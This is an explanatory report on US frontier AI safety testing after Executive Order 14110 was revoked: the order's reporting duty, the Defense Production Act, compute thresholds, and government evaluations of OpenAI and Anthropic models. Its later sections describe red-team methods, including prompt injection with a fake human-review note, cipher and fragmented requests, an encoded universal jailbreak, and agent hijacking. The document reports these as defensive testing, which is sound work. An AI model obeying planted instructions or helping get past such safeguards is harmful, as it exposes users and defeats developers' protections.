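# Frontier AI safety testing after the revocation of US Executive Order 14110

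## What did Executive Order 14110 require of AI developers?

Executive Order 14110 was a presidential directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of its 36 pages gave tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2(a)(i) required companies developing the most powerful AI models to report to the US government on their work, including the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as Shepardson reported in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). He did so through Executive Order 14148, a list of rescissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

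The legal duty to report test results therefore ended in a single day. If developers had tested their models and shared the results because of that duty, they would probably have done less of both afterwards. To judge whether they did, we need to know what the duty covered, which was less than many accounts suggested.

Much of this testing is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or produce dangerous outputs in order to find its weaknesses. A red team might include biologists who pose as amateurs and try to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen. Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model's public release, and in debates about oversight the phrase mostly refers to tests by people outside the company. With a new model, developers usually publish a system card (some call it a model card) that reports the model's capabilities, safety test results and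 safeguards.

### The reporting duty

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the requirement within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, rather than binding companies directly. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied the requirement to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use, it needed at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. It also had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model still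 met the definition if safeguards blocked these uses, for example by making a chatbot refuse questions about nerve agents that the underlying model could answer.

Companies had to supply information "on an ongoing basis" about:

- **Training.** Any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such a model, and the physical and cyber protections around the training process.
- **Model weights.** Who owned and possessed the weights (the parameters of the trained model), and how the company protected them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.
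- **Red-team results.** How the model performed in relevant red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, for instance by adding mitigations.

The order required companies to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance that the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had conducted in four areas: lowering the barrier to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

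Nobody can say for certain what a model will be able to do before it exists, so the order used the total computation spent on training as a stand-in for dangerous capability. Section 4.2(b) left the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until then, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps such as single multiplications. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

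The threshold made the duty easier to administer, but while the interim figures applied, a developer did not have to report a model that reached dangerous capabilities with less computing power. The drafting was also a little awkward, since the threshold clause used the past tense ("was trained") while the duty extended to planned work. A company that planned to exceed the threshold presumably had to report before doing so.

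A separate clause required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, but no information about safety tests. The interim threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, across machines in a single datacentre connected by a fast network. Running at that full theoretical rate, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

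### Why the Defense Production Act

An executive order has the force of law only where it rests on a power the President already holds, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *The AI Executive Order*. Congress had not passed legislation setting guardrails for AI development, so the administration needed an older statute to impose duties on private companies.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, trace the Act's design to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War and describe the three titles still in force. Title I lets the President put government contracts ahead of other customers' orders. Title III provides for loans and purchases to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. Congress has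 gradually widened the definition of national defence. The current definition, quoted by the National Taxpayers Union in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, includes protecting critical infrastructure, a purpose the order explicitly invoked.

The order cited the Defense Production Act as a whole but relied on Title VII's authority to gather information, as the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He considers this authority far more modest than Title I's power to compel production. The relevant provision, section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code), entitles the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where administering the Act calls for it. The scope and purpose of the inquiry must be defined first,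 and there must be assurance that no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate data. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The prison term might well matter to executives of a large technology company, even though the fine would mean little to the company.

Section 705 also bars officials from publishing information that a company submits and asks to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. A developer could therefore have complied fully without any public record of it, so the lack of a record does not show that a developer failed to comply.

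Republicans objected to this use of the Act from the start. At a House hearing in December 2023, committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers called it inconsistent and concerning, Axios reported in *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She pointed out that Biden had not used the same powers to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the Act existed to secure munitions in wartime and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo answered that AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones are part of defence today, even if they are "not tanks and missiles". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which published the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA*, sided with Obernolte and argued that the Act is for overcoming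 shortages of critical defence goods.

The shortage argument looks weak as a reading of section 705. Since 2003 the section has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and it does not require a war or a shortage. The objection is stronger against the red-team item, because what a terrorist could do with a model is not obviously a fact about industrial capacity.

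The statute remained in force after the order was revoked. In February 2026, Rozenshtein wrote that it would expire in September 2026, but the stopgap funding bill that Congress took up that summer extended it again, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The President signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Even if the Act lapsed, section 705 would preserve the power to collect information for two more years. The revocation ended one use of that power, and a president could try to require the reports again without a new law.

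### What the duty left out

Section 4.2(a)(i) did not require any company to run a red-team test. Its interim wording covered testing "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had done none had no results to send. NIST's guidelines were likewise meant to "enable" developers to red-team their models. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, nonetheless described section 4.2 as imposing "testing and reporting requirements". The rule that was to apply once NIST had issued its guidance gives that reading some support, because it was written on the assumption that tests based on the guidance would exist, but it did not require developers to carry them out. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) describes the duty as one of reporting the results of any red-team tests that companies had conducted.

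The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 required companies to provide "information, reports, or records", which they could do without giving government evaluators access to a model. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows inspection of premises and property, but the order did not use that power for AI models. The US AI Safety Institute at NIST obtained access to models through voluntary agreements it signed with developers in 2024.

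The order also set no pass mark. Section 4.2(a)(i) did not require a company that reported alarming results to get approval before releasing the model. The company did not have to publish the results, and companies usually keep this kind of information private, as Axios noted in *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023).

Section 4.2(a)(i) specifies no timing except "on an ongoing basis" and does not mention release. Many summaries nevertheless said the order required developers to share results before releasing their systems to the public. These include Michigan Public's report on the day of the signing (2023), Shepardson's report on the revocation, and the law firm Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration* (2025).

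The mistake probably came from the fact sheet that accompanied the order, the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). After describing the duty, it said "these measures" would make AI systems safe "before companies make them public". This described the purpose of the measures, but readers could easily take it for a deadline. The fact sheet also referred to "all" red-team safety tests, although the order covered only relevant tests under NIST's guidance and, until that guidance was issued, tests in the four listed areas. Fortune (2023) more carefully applied the phrase about public release to NIST's future standards.

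The order did not entitle the government to see test results before a model's release, so a launch without a prior report would not, on the order's wording alone, have been a violation. This may have mattered little in practice, because a company that reported regularly on its planned training would have alerted the government to a model well before launch. The Commerce Department could also have set a stricter timetable when it put the reporting requirement into effect.

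### The promises already in place

An earlier, voluntary arrangement did include testing before release. In July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the time Biden signed the order, fifteen companies had made commitments. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists eight commitments, grouped under safety, security and trust. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biological and cyber threats. PYMNTS's *White House* confirms that this testing was to happen before release.

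According to the Consumer Data Industry Association's summary, the companies also pledged to share information with governments about managing AI risks, and to publish "transparency reports" on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The commitments therefore covered, at least loosely, each way that information about a model's safety can leave the company, but the order made only one of those ways compulsory.

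| Channel | What it involves | Executive Order 14110 | July 2023 commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The company sends its own results and records to the government | Compulsory above the computing threshold | A general promise to share information on managing risks |
| Government access | Government staff run their own tests on the model | Not required | Testing by outsiders promised, with no set role for government |
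| Publication | The company releases results to everyone, usually in a system card | Not required | Public transparency reports promised |

These promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as AP pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not require changes to existing products, according to the text that Digital Watch reproduces in *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*.

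The July 2023 commitments still matter for the comparison because they are its starting point. Most of the seven companies were already red-teaming their models internally by then, but all of them newly agreed to let outside experts test systems before release, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, called the commitments "a bridge to where we need to go". The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. That condition did not depend on Executive Order 14110, so the order's revocation did not release any company from its commitments.

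## Did any company report under the duty before it was revoked?

Some companies probably reported. The Commerce Department sent AI developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and later wrote that it had collected information this way. The department and the White House did not name the companies or give the number of replies in their public statements about the survey, so outsiders cannot tell whether the replies included any red-team results. Companies may have had few such results to send, because nearly every model then in use was trained with fewer operations than the threshold of 10^26.

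### The January 2024 survey

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls and surveys industries important to defence, issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The Bureau sent it to companies identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, as it explained that September in the Federal Register (2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that such a survey was coming and would cover safety testing, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

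On 29 January the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act "to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information", especially safety test results. It states that companies "now must share" the information, but not that any had done so, although some readers took it to mean that the reports had arrived. Carrier Management (2024) wrote the next day that the administration "will start implementing" the requirement, which fits the dates better, since the survey was only three days old when the fact sheet appeared.

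The September notice is better evidence. The Bureau wrote there that it "collected information responsive to the requirements" of the order through the survey. It also proposed that companies which had "already submitted complete information" need not send it again. The Bureau would have had little reason to write that exemption if nobody had replied. Still, the wording does not establish that every recipient answered, and a reply about training plans and the security of model weights would have been "responsive" even without test results.

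Section 705 keeps survey replies confidential, so the lack of published reports is not evidence of whether any company reported. A company could presumably have announced that it had replied, but it would have gained little by doing so.

In the notice, the Bureau also estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and computing clusters. That range is wider than one might expect eight months after a mandatory survey on the subject. The Bureau may have kept it wide to protect confidential replies, or the replies may have left it unsure. The upper figure is an estimate of how many companies exceeded the thresholds, not how many reported, and it includes owners of large clusters as well as companies with very large models.

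### The proposed quarterly rule

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024 the Bureau therefore proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register. It would have applied to anyone in the United States, and to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations anywhere, who conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquired a cluster above the order's threshold, or planned to do either within six months. The reports would have worked as follows:

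1. **Notification.** By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January each year, the developer would email the Bureau to say what it was doing or planned to do in the next six months.
2. **Questions.** The Bureau would reply with questions on the order's topics: training activities and their security, ownership and protection of the weights, red-team results with any mitigations, and other matters of safety or national security. The developer would have 30 days to answer.
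3. **Follow-up.** The developer would have 14 days to correct an incomplete submission and seven days to answer requests for clarification, with extensions possible for the latter.

A developer with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. The Bureau estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the work. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 83 hours a quarter, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time, which is small for a company that can afford such a training run.

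The reporting schedule followed the calendar, regardless of when a developer released a model. For example, a developer might notify the Bureau on 15 April of a model it planned to launch on 1 May. If the Bureau sent its questions on 20 April, the answers, including any red-team results, would be due on 20 May, almost three weeks after the launch. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, had told Carrier Management that the government wanted to know systems were safe "before they're released to the public". The six-month look-ahead would often have given officials early notice of a model, but the rule did not guarantee that they would receive the test results before its release.

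The Bureau also used the notice to answer the complaint that AI safety tests had nothing to do with defence production. It argued that makers of missiles, aircraft and signals equipment already use AI and would need to build dual-use foundation models into their products to stay competitive, so the government had to know whether those models were reliable and hard to attack. This is a sensible reason to ask about reliability and cybersecurity. The link to industry is weaker for red-team results on biological weapons. The Bureau argued that these results would help the government decide whether to invest in the defence industrial base to counter such dangers. A court might have accepted that argument, but this part of the rule was the most open to legal challenge.

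The Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments until 11 October 2024 on its proposed rule, including the computing thresholds, the quarterly schedule and how to store such sensitive data. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank.

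The Bureau does not seem to have issued a final rule in the 101 days between the close of comments and the revocation. A proposed rule is not binding, so the quarterly schedule probably never took effect. That would make the January survey the only compulsory request that the government is publicly known to have made under section 4.2(a)(i). The Bureau may have sent other requests in confidence, but its notice mentions only one. The proposal would also have required companies to report any changes "since the survey", which suggests that they had no regular process for reporting updates in the meantime.

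### Which models crossed the threshold?

To see which models the duty could have reached, we can estimate the operations used in training with a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or fragment of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Bureau's proposal also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so the formula and the threshold use the same unit. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

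Under the formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is about a third of the threshold. The developer would need nearly 42 trillion tokens to take the same model past 10^26. The research group Epoch AI has estimated the figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

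| Model | Estimated training operations | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | one fifth |
| Illustration (400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) | 3.6 × 10^25 | about a third |
| Grok-3 | about 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 times |

Developers rarely publish the inputs, so these are outside estimates and could be far off. GPT-4 would still be below the threshold if its true figure were four times the estimate, and Grok-3 would still be above it if its true figure were a quarter of the estimate.

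Few, if any, models available to the public crossed the threshold before the revocation. In September 2024 the Bureau wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". Developers therefore probably owed the government few, if any, red-team results on those models, though this does not establish that the duty never applied to anyone.

The second half does not follow, because the duty also covered training that was planned or under way. Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024), a law firm's briefing from the week after the survey, quoted the words "planned activities". The Bureau read the order the same way when it proposed requiring developers to report training runs up to six months ahead.

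Training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If xAI had started on 20 January 2025, the day of the revocation, and finished on the last day of February, it would have needed to sustain almost 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second for 39 days. That is more than the theoretical maximum of a cluster at the order's reporting threshold, and large training runs often achieve less than half of the theoretical rate. At 40%, a cluster of exactly that size would have taken about 133 days, so xAI would have had to start by mid-October 2024. It could have started later with a larger cluster, but it would also have needed time to test the model and prepare the launch.

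If Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right, xAI was almost certainly training or planning to train a model above the threshold while the duty was in force. Other developers may have been doing the same with models they released later in 2025. It is not publicly known whether xAI told the government about Grok-3. The company may not have had firm plans for the model when the survey went out in January 2024, and without a final rule it had no fixed deadline for an update.

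### What the revocation ended

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, most of them on subjects such as diversity, climate and immigration. Executive Order 14110 was 59th on the list. Trump did not single out the reporting duty or give a reason for ending it.

Three days later Trump signed a second order, which some accounts mistakenly credit with the revocation. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) opens by saying that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but its section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which shows that the revocation came earlier. Trump confirmed the sequence in a March letter to the Speaker of the House, which the White House published as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

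The second order told three presidential advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that might hinder American "global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and to grant any available exemptions until they could do so. Executive Order 14148 had already ordered a more general review of actions taken under all 78 documents.

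The President's instruction to the Commerce Secretary to require reports lapsed on 20 January, along with the interim thresholds and the instruction to collect reports on computing clusters. The department kept its power under section 705 to ask for the information, because Executive Order 14148 did not revoke Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which delegated that power to it. Executive Order 14148 also stated that it did not impair any authority the law gives to an agency.

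It is less clear whether companies still had to answer the survey. The Bureau had issued it under a statute that was still in force, so a lawyer could argue that an unanswered survey remained binding until the department withdrew it. In practice this hardly mattered, since the survey was a year old and the new administration had told agencies to remove obstacles to AI development. Neither of Trump's orders mentions the survey or the proposed rule, and neither lifts the confidentiality of information companies had already submitted.

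The Bureau has continued to survey other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America published an announcement that the Bureau would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on barriers to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

### Would the duty have expired anyway?

The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress extends it, and at the time of the revocation it was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress missed that deadline, and *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, reports that most of the Act's authorities expired that day. Taxpayers for Common Sense dates the gap from October to November 2025. The earliest the duty could have expired with the Act was therefore more than eight months after Trump ended it by order.

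Even then, the government could probably have continued to require reports throughout the gap, because section 705 allows two further years for demanding information. The Act's sunset clause, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Termination of chapter* (2026), exempts four sections from expiry, and section 705 is not one of them. Read alone, the clause implies that the power expired with the rest of the Act, but that reading would make the two further years pointless.

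On the stricter reading, the government would have lost the power only briefly. Congress extended the Act in November 2025 to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025) and in December to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). On 22 October, after the September stopgap law, Trump invoked the Act to support oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*), so his administration regarded it as still in force.

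In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill with a longer extension, which would carry the expiring provisions through to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The short extensions would have made the duty's legal basis somewhat precarious from late 2025 onwards if Executive Order 14110 had stayed in place, but they would not have ended it in January 2025.

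## Did OpenAI and Anthropic keep giving US evaluators early access?

OpenAI and Anthropic probably did keep giving US government evaluators early access. Both gave them access to unreleased models in late 2024, while Executive Order 14110 was in force, and again in mid-2025, months after it was revoked. The access Anthropic described in 2025 went deeper than anything on public record from 2024. In May 2026 the government still described both arrangements as active. It is harder to tell how many releases the evaluators saw, or how long before launch.

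Since the order had never required access, both companies gave it under voluntary agreements that they had signed in August 2024.

### The August 2024 agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) announced that it had signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do and are usually not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each one set up a framework for US AISI to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The parties would also jointly research how to measure models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) to suggest safety improvements to both companies. UK AISI, a British government body that tests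 models by voluntary arrangement, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Anthropic had shared an unreleased model with the British government before it signed an agreement with the American one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, wrote that week that UK AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024.

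Jackson called the memoranda "non-legally binding", so a company could have broken its promise to show US AISI a model before release without breaking the law. That may have been part of the appeal. In the same week, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have penalised AI developers for violations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the news of the memoranda by writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at the bill.

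The order mattered indirectly to these agreements. The government had set up US AISI following the order, and NIST wrote that the evaluations would build on the order and the companies' earlier commitments to the White House. The revocation therefore removed some of the agreements' political basis but did not change any obligation in them.

NIST's announcement sets no minimum period of access before a launch and gives US AISI no power to delay one. It also doesn't commit the institute or the companies to publishing what the tests find, so both sides could keep to the agreements without outsiders learning of any tests. A month later, Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* asked how much the companies would share, and noted that a comparable 2023 arrangement with UK AISI had produced "varied results". Such opacity is normal in the field. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*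 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, developers who let outsiders examine non-public information typically do so through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

The announcement also does not define a "major" new model. Anthropic (2026) later described Claude Sonnet 5 as its most capable Sonnet-class model, but said it did not advance the company's capability frontier because its Opus and Mythos models were stronger. It is debatable whether such a model should go to the government first, so a release without a US test is not necessarily a lapse.

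### Two joint tests in late 2024

Before the revocation, US AISI and UK AISI published two joint tests under these arrangements. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The institutes gave each developer their findings before the model's public release. These tests are the natural baseline for early access after the revocation.

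The two institutes ran separate but complementary tests. For both models they looked at biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. For Claude they also tested safeguards, meaning the measures that stop a model from answering harmful requests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four methods:

- **Question answering.** The model answered questions with known answers. Another model usually did the grading, and a human checked it.
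- **Agent tasks.** The evaluators gave the model software tools and a goal in a virtual environment, and let it act step by step until it succeeded or ran out of steps.
- **Qualitative probing.** A scientist watched the model at work to understand what it could and could not do.
- **Red-teaming.** Specialists tried to write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

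They used all but the last on o1. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the cyber tests of that model, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biological tests.

The institutes compared each model with several existing models from the same two companies, because a raw score is hard to interpret by itself. The table shows the main numerical results beside those of the best comparison model in each test.

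| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

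In the third row, 0% means the model made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best improvement by humans. The other rows give the share of tasks the model completed.

Neither model appeared to be a large advance in dangerous capability. Claude solved 13 of the US cyber challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. The clearest advance was that o1 solved 18 out of 40, including three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, however, o1 did worse than the best comparison model. NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margins of error.

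Comparing the two tests with each other is even riskier. The upgraded Claude scored 57% on improving machine-learning models in its own test. A month later it was one of the comparison models for o1, and the best of those scored only 49%. On UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, Claude had scored 36%, but the best comparison model in the o1 test scored 46%. The evaluators may have changed their set-up between the tests, or the scores may vary a lot from run to run, so these figures can't establish a trend.

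In biology, US AISI found that both models performed about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice research questions. Claude did much worse than human experts on most of them, but sometimes did better when US AISI gave it bioinformatics software, which analyses biological data such as DNA sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biological findings for either model.

The safeguard results were the least favorable to Anthropic. US AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks on Claude, and in most cases they got past the built-in safeguards it tested. UK AISI also used jailbreaks of its own and reported that attackers could "routinely" get past the safeguards. US AISI used a language model to grade the answers, and the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes the grader's instructions in an appendix. Both institutes considered the result consistent with earlier research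 on other companies' systems, and NIST noted that developers may have other protections against misuse. Anthropic had these findings before launch, but NIST did not report whether the company changed anything because of them, and the non-binding agreement could hardly have forced it to.

One drawback of early access is that evaluators may get an unfinished model. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. NIST wrote that a version better optimised for tool use might have scored higher on many of the tests, and made no claims about any other version. It called the findings from both evaluations preliminary because the evaluators had limited time and resources.

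NIST published its summary of the Claude test four weeks after the model's release and its summary of the o1 test 13 days after that model's release. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reported that the two institutes had tested a version of the model but left out their findings.

### What the evaluators found in 2025

On 12 September 2025, almost eight months after the revocation, both companies published accounts of their work with the two governments. By then the Trump administration had renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

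Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that both bodies had tested its Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before deployment. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, and Anthropic uses these ones to detect and block jailbreaks. The government testers found weaknesses of several kinds both before and after launch:

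- They got past early classifiers with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads. A false note that a human had already reviewed the content could be enough.
- They disguised harmful requests with ciphers and swapped characters, or split them into fragments that looked harmless one at a time.
- They developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that Anthropic's usual detection missed it.
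- They built an automated system that kept refining its own attacks and turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Anthropic patched the prompt injection flaws and improved its detection of disguised text. It restructured its safeguards in response to the encoded universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. In September 2025 it was still using the automated system's output to make improvements. Anthropic's account is much better evidence that access had an effect than anything from 2024, because it ties particular findings to particular changes. But it does not separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's, so readers cannot tell how much the American evaluators contributed.

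The evaluators had more to work with in 2025 than the published 2024 tests describe. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, NIST had reported only that the institutes tested a version of the safeguards during a limited period of access. By 2025 Anthropic was giving both bodies prototypes of safeguards that were not yet in use, along with versions of its models that ranged from fully protected to unprotected. An unprotected version lets testers find out what the model could do for an attacker who got past every safeguard. The testers also received internal documents on how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. As they tried out attacks, they could see the classifiers' scores, which helped them tell whether a failed attempt had come close. At critical moments, Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily.

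In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and operate a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

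CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which an outsider plants instructions that the AI system follows as though they came from its user. The combination worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried four times would have had about a 94% chance (1 − 0.5^4) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

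CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI wrote that this access helped the team understand how the system was built, and that the red-teaming came after the release. So some users probably had the product while it still had the flaws. The timing was worse than in the two joint tests of 2024, when the developer had the findings before launch, although it is difficult to test the security of a complete product before it exists.

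OpenAI also described a longer project with UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse, covering both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The British team began in May 2025, met OpenAI staff about once a week and filed more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI's account of this project mentions only the British team, though the same article describes CAISI's project. CAISI's work with OpenAI went beyond ChatGPT agent, however. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had been evaluating its models' capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and other national security fields "for more than a year".

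Both companies had reasons to present these collaborations well, and they chose which findings to describe. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. But government statements also support the basic facts. NIST confirmed that CAISI had worked with both companies to find security problems and that they had made concrete improvements as a result, and UK AISI welcomed the two accounts as descriptions of its own continuing work. These statements are strong evidence that substantial access continued into the summer of 2025, but weaker evidence that every important problem came to light or that the companies fixed all of them.

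### The renegotiated agreements

By May 2026 the government and the two companies had revised the 2024 memoranda. On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with other developers and said the earlier partnerships had been "renegotiated" to reflect both the Commerce Secretary's instructions to CAISI and the Trump administration's AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

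Neither statement gives a date for the renegotiation, and NIST described the terms of all its agreements with developers together, without specifying what had changed for OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the work under the agreements included evaluating models before release, assessing them afterwards, and other research, all of which the August 2024 memoranda had already provided for. The most visible difference is in emphasis. NIST now wrote of national security and of understanding "the state of international AI competition", whereas in 2024 it had written of safe and trustworthy innovation.

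Some of the practical arrangements seem to have developed. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which is useful when the test questions or the evaluators' knowledge of weapons are secret. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. This formalised what US AISI had already done when it brought in the National Security Agency and others for the o1 test. NIST also reported that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this does not establish that the agreements require them to.

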